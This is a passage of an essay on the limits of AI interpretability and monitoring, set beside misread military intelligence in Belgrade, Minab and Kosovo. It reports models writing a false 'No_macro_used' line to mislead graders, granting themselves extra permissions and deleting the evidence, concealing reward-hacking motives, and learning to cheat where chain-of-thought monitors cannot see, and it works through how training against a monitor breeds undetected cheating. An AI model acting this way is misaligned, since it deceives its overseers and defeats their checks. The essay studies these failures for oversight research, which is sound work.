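Someone examining a real model doesn't know which concepts to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts, because it looks for them by rewriting the model's activations as a sum of a few fixed patterns. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the passages in which each pattern is strongest and label it.

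An autoencoder is trained to rebuild a model's activations using few features at a time, and those features may not match the concepts the model actually uses. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, tested whether autoencoders could recover known patterns from artificial data, made by squeezing 3,200 patterns into 100 numbers. Two common types of autoencoder accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered only three of the patterns. A third type recovered 99.9%, so the approach can work, but with a real model nobody has the true list to check against. When the researchers made some patterns much more frequent than others, which is probably closer to real language, the first two types recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all among the most frequent. This bias is worrying in a safety tool because the concepts an overseer most wants to find may be among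 the rarest.

Models trained on chess games allow a fairer check, since researchers know the position on the board. Karvonen and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that the best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1 at identifying facts about the board from a model's activations. Probes, which are simple detectors trained to find a property the researcher chooses in advance, scored 0.98 on the same activations. The recorded activations contained the information, but the autoencoders, which were not told what to look for, missed about half of it. So overseers may be much better at noticing dangers they have already thought of than at noticing others.

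Circuit tracing tries to show how one concept leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, carry it out in five steps:

1. They train a large set of features to imitate the parts of the model that process each token, which gives them a "replacement model" with more readable parts.
2. They run it on one prompt and add a correction, called an error node, wherever its numbers differ from the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
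3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later feature and the final answer, and draw the result as a graph.
4. They remove the least influential features, typically nine tenths of them, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained, and group similar ones by hand.
5. They suppress or swap features in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

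The last step can give impressive results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model works out the state on its way to naming the city.

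How much of a model these methods explain depends on the measure. On a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original half the time, after the researchers had removed the easy prompts. It matches the original exactly once error nodes are added, but only because they contain whatever the features missed. In a typical graph, 39% of the influence on the answer traced back to these error nodes, which nobody can interpret. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graphs also show that information moved from one word to another but not why, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

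Shi and colleagues warn against comparing these percentages, because one measures activations, another measures paths through a graph and another counts prompts. More features would help with the first of these, but perhaps only up to a point. Engels and colleagues measured how much of the variation in one of Google's Gemma 2 models was left unexplained by autoencoders with different numbers of features, *n*, and fitted the formula:

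unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. Extending the curve beyond the data gives a minimum share of 18.6%, however many features one adds, but a different method might get below that.

Researchers have since tried other methods. One splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, but by 2026 researchers had applied it only to models of roughly 100 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Even in those models, an automated search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another method, which turns activations directly into text.

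None of these percentages measures how much of what matters has been explained. In another 2026 experiment that the survey discusses, Gurnee and colleagues split a model's internal representation of a concept into two parts, one of which contained only 6 to 7% of the variation. When they swapped that small part for the matching part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger part had that effect in only 5%. The experiment used a company's private models and has no known replication, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But if such a small part of a representation can matter so much, the fifth of a model's activations that the features fail to reconstruct might contain almost nothing an overseer needs, or most of it.

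## Knowing what a signal means

An overseer who has picked out the right signal still has to work out what it means. This step is easy to skip, because the meaning of a sharp photograph or a fluent sentence seems obvious. In Belgrade in 1999, and apparently in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, American weapons hit the place planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what was there.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

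In the spring of 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, the CIA proposed attacking the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency involved in buying military supplies. The CIA had a street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates, and none of the three maps its officers consulted showed the building. Pickering (1999), the American diplomat who later explained the attack to the Chinese government, described in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* how an intelligence officer estimated the position from three landmarks with known addresses, each about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, wrongly assuming that house numbers ran the same way along parallel streets. The lines led to the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the intended target. Around midnight on 7 May, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy,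 killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 members of staff.

Analysts had looked at satellite images of the building and seen no flag, seal or other marking of an embassy. They had also checked the coordinates against several databases, including a "no-hit list" of places that aircraft must avoid. All of them put the embassy about four miles away, at an address it had left in 1996. The no-hit list repeated the target database's mistake because its compilers had not built it independently. Later reviewers only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had already entered. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, his testimony to Congress as director of the CIA, Tenet (1999) called this process "circular". Nobody at the CIA's three review meetings asked how the officer had found the location, and the file carried no warning that it was an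 estimate.

The embassy's correct address was in the phone book, American diplomats had visited the building, and some CIA staff knew where it was. Nobody asked them because nobody was looking for an embassy. One intelligence officer who was not involved in the operation remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, found evidence for his view that evening, and then left for a training course. By the time he reached the task force again, the bomber was on its way, and the people he spoke to thought he meant the building was a legitimate target anyway.

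China did not accept this American account. CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported that the Chinese government called it "unconvincing" and thought the United States must have known where the embassy was. If the attack was deliberate, we can learn nothing from it about misread signals. But the American account is detailed and unflattering, and it at least describes a plausible way for a large organisation to go wrong.

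If that version is correct, better sensors would probably not have saved the embassy. A sharper satellite photograph would still have shown an office block. A low-flying drone might have spotted a nameplate by the door, but only if someone had thought to check who occupied the building, and they could have done that with a phone book.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in a reconstruction of the attack. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts the death toll at about 180, while Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts it at more than 150. The school stood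 beside, or possibly inside, a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

Satellite images leave little doubt that the site had changed years earlier. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances were built between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017.

The reason American planners did not act on these changes is much less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In March, after the press reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability. In May the head of Central Command, which ran the operation, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". KEYT, an American broadcaster, later reported lawmakers'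 complaint that Central Command had been holding a first version of the report since April.

The fullest account of the causes comes from unnamed officials quoted by American media in September. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command also relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting software, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. By then the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

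People dispute how much AI is to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It noted that human reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with earlier ones, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. These accounts may be compatible, because the human error may have been trusting a program to make a check that its maker never promised.

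More sensors would have helped even less in Minab than in Belgrade. The Minab images showed what the building was, which the Belgrade images did not, and if the September reports are right, an analyst had understood them seven years before the attack. The knowledge then stayed in the wrong database. A newer photograph would have helped only if someone had the job of comparing it with the old ones, whereas a working link between the two systems might have been enough.

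### Turning activations into sentences

Interpretability researchers can copy a model's activations exactly, which is more than any satellite can do for a building. They then have the CIA's problem of attaching the right label. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which the company announced in May 2026, are meant to make this easier by turning an activation straight into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out the method:

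1. Researchers run some text through the target model, whose weights they keep fixed, and copy the activation *h* for one token at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives *h* in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads the explanation without seeing *h* and produces its own list of numbers, *ĥ*.
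4. The training program measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. It adjusts the reconstructor to shrink that distance, and rewards the verbaliser for explanations that make it small.

The score is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip:

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

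This score doesn't require the explanation to be in English, or even to mean anything. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model reading the passage must be "thinking about". During later training, they penalise the verbaliser for straying far from that style. So the explanations sound like reports of thought partly because the verbaliser was first trained to imitate such reports.

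### Why a good score does not make an explanation true

A description can pick something out without being right about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of an explanation that makes two claims. The first is that an activation goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words happened to shift the reconstructed numbers. Similarly, the coordinates in Belgrade would have brought the bombs to the same building whatever name was on the target sheet.

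*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test by Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method. His explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. One AI judge saw only an explanation and had to choose the true continuation of the original text from ten options. Another judge also saw the original text and checked each claim in the explanation against it.

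| Model explained | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The same explanations were therefore very informative but mostly unsupported by the text. In one case the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation called him both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Someone reading the explanation could tell that the passage was about a person's real name but would get the name wrong. These figures may slightly understate the method's accuracy, because a claim about what the model was computing might be true even if the text doesn't support it, but invented names are plainly errors.

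Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already admitted that their explanations contain invented details. They found that claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Training should therefore have made false claims somewhat rarer, but their rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, an index that combined unsupported claims with faults in the writing rose as the reconstruction score improved. All these measurements concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has a comparable error rate for the claims a safety auditor wants, which are about what the model was thinking.

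The score can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. In Anthropic's method, both *h* and *ĥ* have length 1. Lek and colleagues show that the smallest average error any reconstructor can then achieve from an explanation *z* is 2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖, where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that might have produced *z*. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, which average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no explanation. The researchers designed a different reward that counts such information. It slowed the growth of unsupported claims on all three of their models, which suggests that part of the problem is fixable.

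Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy: near the end of training, they had an AI judge reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is one way to avoid making false claims. The judge could check only what was in the text, so this remedy too leaves claims about the model's thinking largely unchecked.

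### The auditing game

An explanation with many wrong details may still lead an investigator to the right answer. Anthropic tested this with an auditing game, similar to the exercise Amodei had cited a year earlier. Researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive. First they trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

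An AI agent then investigated the model by talking to it and using whatever tools the researchers allowed. To succeed, the agent had to discover the common cause of the model's odd habits, which was that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in the reward programs. Listing the habits was not enough. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

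This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, repeating the audit 20 times would give about a 92% chance of at least one correct report. It would also produce 17 or 18 wrong reports on average, and on a real model nobody would have an answer key to tell them apart.

Anthropic describes the game as a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously. The result may overstate how well the method works. The researchers placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found features for the hidden motive. Another autoencoder, placed two thirds of the way through the model, produced explanations that mentioned particular biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the doctored model, so it had the Oxford study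 in its own weights and may sometimes have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the problem, but it matters to anyone who treats the explanation as a reading of the target's internal state.

The other fault that Anthropic admits is that the verbaliser takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to choose which parts to examine. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated a result, because the signs of fabrication ran through the whole made-up passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start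 of the model's reply. So even this method, which takes less computation, works best for someone who already has some idea of what to look for.

### Whether models write down their reasons

A model's chain of thought is easier to read than its activations, and OpenAI's confidence in its monitor depended heavily on the chain of thought. Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by using hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that someone favours option B, then ask again without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint influenced the first answer, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it.

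A model's written reasoning often doesn't show what led to its answer. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 in which models acted on hints in their prompts without mentioning them in their reasoning. In related work, Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or put errors into it, and the model's final answer often stayed the same. In those cases, the answer cannot have depended much on the written steps.

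The chain of thought still has some value as evidence despite these experiments. If a model writes that it plans to disable a safeguard, a monitor should raise the alarm. But a monitor that finds nothing can rely only on the absence of a motive from the text, which is weak evidence that no such motive exists.

Hints are also an artificially easy case, because the experimenter knows what to look for. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that arose on its own. An AI investigator searched models' responses for odd behaviour, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour persisted. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min", it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator then renamed the inputs "a" and "b", leaving the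 arithmetic unchanged, and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names had misled the model.

The researchers then gave another AI model the original transcript and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved the predictions. The explanations usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, those from natural language autoencoders included an explicit causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers also ran the procedure on models that write out their reasoning, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to that reasoning.

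This is probably the year's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to read a model's motives directly. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which developed one of the tools, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain it. The test barred the predictors from experimenting on the model, because an experiment would have revealed the answer. It therefore measures what people can learn by looking, which is fairly comparable to studying the satellite photographs but doesn't cover everything an AI developer can do.

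Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in a test with hints. They showed a small model 30 questions with a black square marking the correct answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the final question wrong, a judge read an explanation of its activation at the square and decided whether the square had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect the activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better explanations of the activations will not provide that information.

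### What Anthropic found unsaid

Natural language autoencoders have nonetheless turned up things that models left out of their written output. In one training task, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). The model used one anyway and added a line setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its text gave no reason, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. Bazzani and Mossing recount another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic's researchers have also found signs that models recognised a test without mentioning it.

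Anyone who reads the macro script can confirm that it contained a macro and a false statement about it. Only the claim about motive depends on the autoencoder's explanation, and such explanations are sometimes wrong. An auditor should therefore be worried by a suspicious script even if the explanation is wrong or suggests an innocent motive.

A simpler experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives better evidence of motive. When the researchers asked the model for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a line to its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number instead, without mentioning the reward. The comparison shows that the added line changed the answer. We can therefore conclude, without trusting an autoencoder, that the model's output omitted something that influenced it.

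### Testing a label by changing what it describes

The researchers then took the autoencoder's explanation from the point where Opus 4.6 had just read the line about the reward, and changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation as it worked. The model began to give odd numbers much more often, and random changes of the same kind had less effect. The researchers used the same method on a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, and the model's next line changed to match about half the time.

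Swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku tested what the feature stood for, and the test could have failed. If the feature had stood for something else, there would have been no reason to expect the answer "Sacramento". Analysts had no equivalent test in Belgrade, because they could not change a building's occupant and see whether its roof looked different.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions are the best available check but think people read too much into them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" shows that something in the activation affects the choice of number, but not that the model believes it will receive a reward. The activation might equally represent the wording of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers, either of which would respond to the same change. This objection hardly matters for many purposes, because an overseer mainly needs to know which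 conditions will change the behaviour. It becomes serious when two interpretations predict the same behaviour now but different behaviour later, as might happen with a wish to help users and a wish to please graders.

Checking one method against another can rule out some explanations, if the methods don't share the same mistake. In one audit, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had worked out earlier, and circuit tracing, a separate technique, supported the same conclusion. Early versions of the model also sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated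 question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

The search of the training data is a stronger check than circuit tracing, because the faulty examples would have been there whether or not the autoencoder worked. Circuit tracing uses different tools from the autoencoder, but it examines the same model and has to approximate parts of it. The reconstruction score is a much weaker check. The verbaliser and the reconstructor begin as copies of one model, learn from summaries by another Claude model, and train together, so they can end up with the same error, as the target database and the no-hit list did in Belgrade. An auditor needs evidence from another source to check an explanation independently. For a suspected hidden motive, that usually means devising a situation in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

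## When the watched party changes what can be seen

Nobody in the Belgrade embassy or the Minab school was trying to mislead the analysts who got those buildings wrong, but an enemy army usually does try. Clausewitz thought war differed from other skilled work because a commander acts on something alive that reacts, while a craftsman acts on lifeless matter and an artist on feelings that yield. The enemy therefore partly chooses what a general's sensors pick up.

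The officers who wrote American doctrine knew this. McMaster notes that in the joint concept they were drafting in 2003, they described future enemies as adaptive and expected them to disguise their behaviour and blur the line between soldiers and civilians. Yet they still took American information superiority for granted and reduced the enemy to "a system of nodes and linkages". NATO's war over Kosovo had tested the assumption of information superiority four years earlier.

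### Hiding an army in Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, whose forces were attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. NATO had prepared for only a few days of strikes, but the campaign lasted 78. *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority* (Thomas, 2000) points out that NATO had almost total information superiority by the official American definition. NATO aircraft flew 37,000 missions, against about ten by Yugoslav fighters. Nobody jammed NATO's radars or radios, and it watched the ground with satellites, drones and radar planes. Thomas nonetheless concluded that Yugoslav forces had manipulated NATO's picture of the battlefield more often than anyone expected.

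They did this partly by learning NATO's habits. They knew from the Gulf War and Bosnia when reconnaissance aircraft and satellites were likely to pass. According to Thomas, they parked real armoured vehicles in view of the cameras, then replaced them with decoys, such as an old tractor with a telephone pole for a gun. They also built tanks out of milk-carton material and tilted the chimneys of wood stoves to look like gun barrels. A Yugoslav official told Fisk (*How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, 1999) that NATO needed at least 12 hours to spot a vehicle and come back to bomb it, so crews moved their equipment every 12 hours.

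Officials boasting after a war are not the most reliable witnesses, but at least one American pilot gave a similar account. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) looked back on his 28 missions in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft and wrote that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. The last moving vehicle he attacked was a self-propelled gun (artillery on its own tracked vehicle), which he destroyed with help from a drone on 8 April as it drove through a village. Yugoslav troops had started to move at night, under cloud or in civilian cars. Kosovo was often cloudy, and only 21 of the 78 days had good weather overall.

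On 12 May Haun spotted a metal barn, 200 feet long, near the village of Viti. Muddy tracks from heavy vehicles ran to the barn from freshly dug earth banks of the kind that protected Yugoslav tanks. Intelligence had reported tanks in the village, and a drone had seen military vehicles entering a similar building the day before. Haun got permission to attack and bombed the barn. For more than a decade he believed that he had hit Yugoslav armour, but the barn had contained a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. When he visited in 2010, the farmer's family told him the troops had left the day before the strike. His clues had been accurate but were a day out of date.

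The most important adaptation needed no decoys. The men driving Albanians from their homes could do it without the tanks NATO was hunting, so even a perfect count of destroyed tanks would have given NATO very little information about the violence it had gone to war to stop. Haun watched soldiers take civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack, and drive them from village to village. Thomas notes that the police and paramilitaries who carried out much of the expulsion left little for sensors to detect. According to *Disjointed War*, RAND's history of the campaign, the number of Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting.

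### Counting the tanks

NATO's count of destroyed weapons was imperfect. On 19 May its spokesman said the bombing had destroyed a third of the Yugoslav tanks and artillery in Kosovo. The later totals differ by a factor of nine for tanks and far more for some other weapons.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
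| NATO's assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

The Pentagon published its figures on 10 June, as the bombing ended. William Cohen, the secretary of defence, said NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery and over a third of the armoured vehicles. His department's slide did not specify whether the vehicles counted had been destroyed, damaged or only attacked.

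General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, then had a team check the claims. The team accepted a pilot's reported strike if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a witness. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives the results for the 181 reported hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 hits on other evidence, for the total of 93. Of the rest, 19 were duplicates, nine were decoys, and 60 could not be confirmed.

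Newsweek's much lower figures came from a draft by the experts who had searched the ground that July. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. A British minister told Parliament that NATO's 93 vehicles were "destroyed or damaged" and that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns (Hansard, 2000). Newsweek's 14 therefore appears to cover only tanks, and the fair comparison is between 93 vehicles hit and 26 wrecks found.

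Reporters on the ground saw even less. Fisk drove 400 miles through some of the most heavily bombed areas and found four damaged army trucks, two abandoned lorries and a destroyed jeep. A Newsweek reporter found one destroyed tank in ten days. Driving around was a better way to sample than it sounds, because the official searchers also found almost all of their wrecks on or near roads.

That leaves the 67 vehicles that NATO counted without a wreck. John Barry, co-author of the Newsweek story, and Stephen Aubin, who defended NATO's figures, argued about them in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). Barry wrote that 55% of the strikes NATO had accepted, on every kind of vehicle, rested on the pilot's report and one other source. In just over four in ten of those cases, he said, the other source was a satellite that had detected a flash. If so, the only corroboration for more than a fifth of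 NATO's confirmed strikes was evidence that a bomb had exploded, which nobody disputed. Aubin replied that the second source in this group was strong enough to remove all doubt, but he did not address the flashes.

They also disagreed about where the missing vehicles had gone. Aubin said the Yugoslavs had taken damaged equipment away, as armies normally do, and that NATO had video of transporters carrying vehicles under tarpaulins. Rebecca Grant, a former Air Force consultant on the campaign, wrote in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) that the Yugoslavs used about a hundred transporters to remove tanks. Barry answered that the searchers had found neither drag marks nor debris in the craters. *Disjointed War* also calls it doubtful that an army with few transporters, under constant threat of air attack, would have risked them to recover scrap. Haun's visit supports Aubin's account a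 little, since villagers told Haun that either the Yugoslavs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away some of the vehicles his flight had hit.

Yugoslavia's own arms-control returns do not settle the matter. Between January 1999 and January 2000, its declared holdings fell by only nine tanks and one self-propelled gun, but NATO's searchers had found 26 wrecks of those two kinds. Either the returns were wrong, or some of the wrecks were of types the returns did not cover or had been scrap before the war. *Disjointed War* treats the returns as a rough guide to the trend and concludes that the damage was "relatively modest". That is probably right for vehicles destroyed outright, but nobody knows how many others were hit, repaired and returned to service.

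Decoys make the count less accurate, and more checking may not fix this. Grant reports only 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, whereas *Aviation Week*, according to Thomas, put the number of hits on decoys at 500. NATO's assessors could subtract only the decoys they recognised, so they counted any decoy that fooled them as a tank. Haun defends the pilots for hitting anything that looked like a tank, because bombs were plentiful and targets were rare. A pilot who hit a decoy wasted only one bomb, but the mistake could give a commander a false idea of how the war was going.

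Even an accurate count of destroyed tanks would have been hard to interpret. Haun points out that a low number could mean the air attacks had failed, or that they had frightened the Yugoslavs into keeping their tanks hidden. Clark preferred the second reading, but it is less persuasive because the Yugoslav campaign against civilians didn't need the tanks.

### Three agents with clean records

Clausewitz's point applies to AI only if a model reacts to its overseers in some relevant sense. Suppose three companies each check a coding agent, find nothing wrong, and later discover that it has been cheating on real work by making programs pass their tests without doing the job.

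One agent hid its cheating on purpose. It had a goal that cheating helped it reach, took the monitor into account, and chose actions the monitor was unlikely to flag. This case is the closest to what the Yugoslav army did, and it requires something that can fairly be called intent.

Another agent had no goal that involved the monitor. During training, its developer penalised every attempt at cheating that the monitor flagged and unknowingly rewarded the attempts it missed, so the agent learned to cheat in ways the monitor didn't catch. Haun describes the battlefield in Kosovo as one "where Darwin rules". Selection of this kind probably happened there too, alongside the deliberate deception, since crews who parked in the open lost their vehicles and crews who happened to park under trees did not.

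The remaining agent cheated only on real work, because it had learned to recognise a test. Perhaps the tests were unusually tidy, or resembled published examples in its training data, and training had made it careful in such settings. It could have learned to behave differently in tests and in real work without wanting to deceive anyone.

The three records look alike, but an experiment might separate them. If the developer convincingly tells each agent that nobody is monitoring it, the agent that hides on purpose should cheat more openly. The agent shaped by the monitor's mistakes should carry on as before, since it never took the monitor into account. The agent that recognises tests should change only if the message makes its situation look more or less like a test, and in practice such a message looks very much like part of one.

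### Training against a monitor

The agent without intent may be the hardest to imagine, but a simple numerical example shows how it can arise. Suppose a model can approach a difficult programming task in three ways: honest work, obvious cheating or subtle cheating. Honest work passes the tests 60% of the time. Both kinds of cheating always pass, but the monitor flags all obvious cheating and no subtle cheating. At first the model works honestly 80% of the time, cheats obviously 18% of the time and cheats subtly 2% of the time, so the monitor catches nine cheats out of ten.

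The developer gives a reward of 1 for passing without a flag and 0 otherwise. In a crude model of training, each round changes the share of each approach in proportion to its average reward:

new share = (old share × average reward) / (sum of old share × average reward over all three approaches)

The table compares this with a developer who still runs the monitor but doesn't let its flags affect the reward.

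| Situation | Honest | Obvious cheating | Subtle cheating | Share of cheating flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 18% | 2% | 90% |
| After ten rounds, with flags affecting the reward | 19% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| After ten rounds, with flags not affecting the reward | 2% | 88% | 10% | 90% |

The developer who punished flagged attempts has a model that cheats four times out of five and a monitor that reports no problem. The other developer's model cheats even more, but that developer can see the cheating and will presumably stop and repair the tests. Real training is much messier. Monitors catch some subtle cheats, and punishing obvious ones may teach a model to be more honest in general. The example shows only that a monitor can stop detecting cheating even when the model has nothing resembling a plan to evade it.

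In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, while another model read its chain of thought. The monitor was good at spotting cheating because the model often wrote down what it was going to do. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model eventually learned to keep its intentions out of the text while it continued to cheat. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought, even though it may bring improvements at first. For the same reason, Amodei advises against training on what interpretability tools show.

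Keeping a monitor out of the reward does not protect it completely. Suppose a training method gives 95% of the models it produces a hidden flaw, and a monitor that developers use only for final checks catches nine flawed models in ten and never flags a sound one. A developer who trains one model after another until one passes will release a flawed model about two times in three:

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.66

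In this example, the developer kept trying until the monitor made a mistake, and no model adapted to anything. After a model is rejected, the developer should therefore change the training method, because each new attempt with the same method gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake.

### Recognising a test

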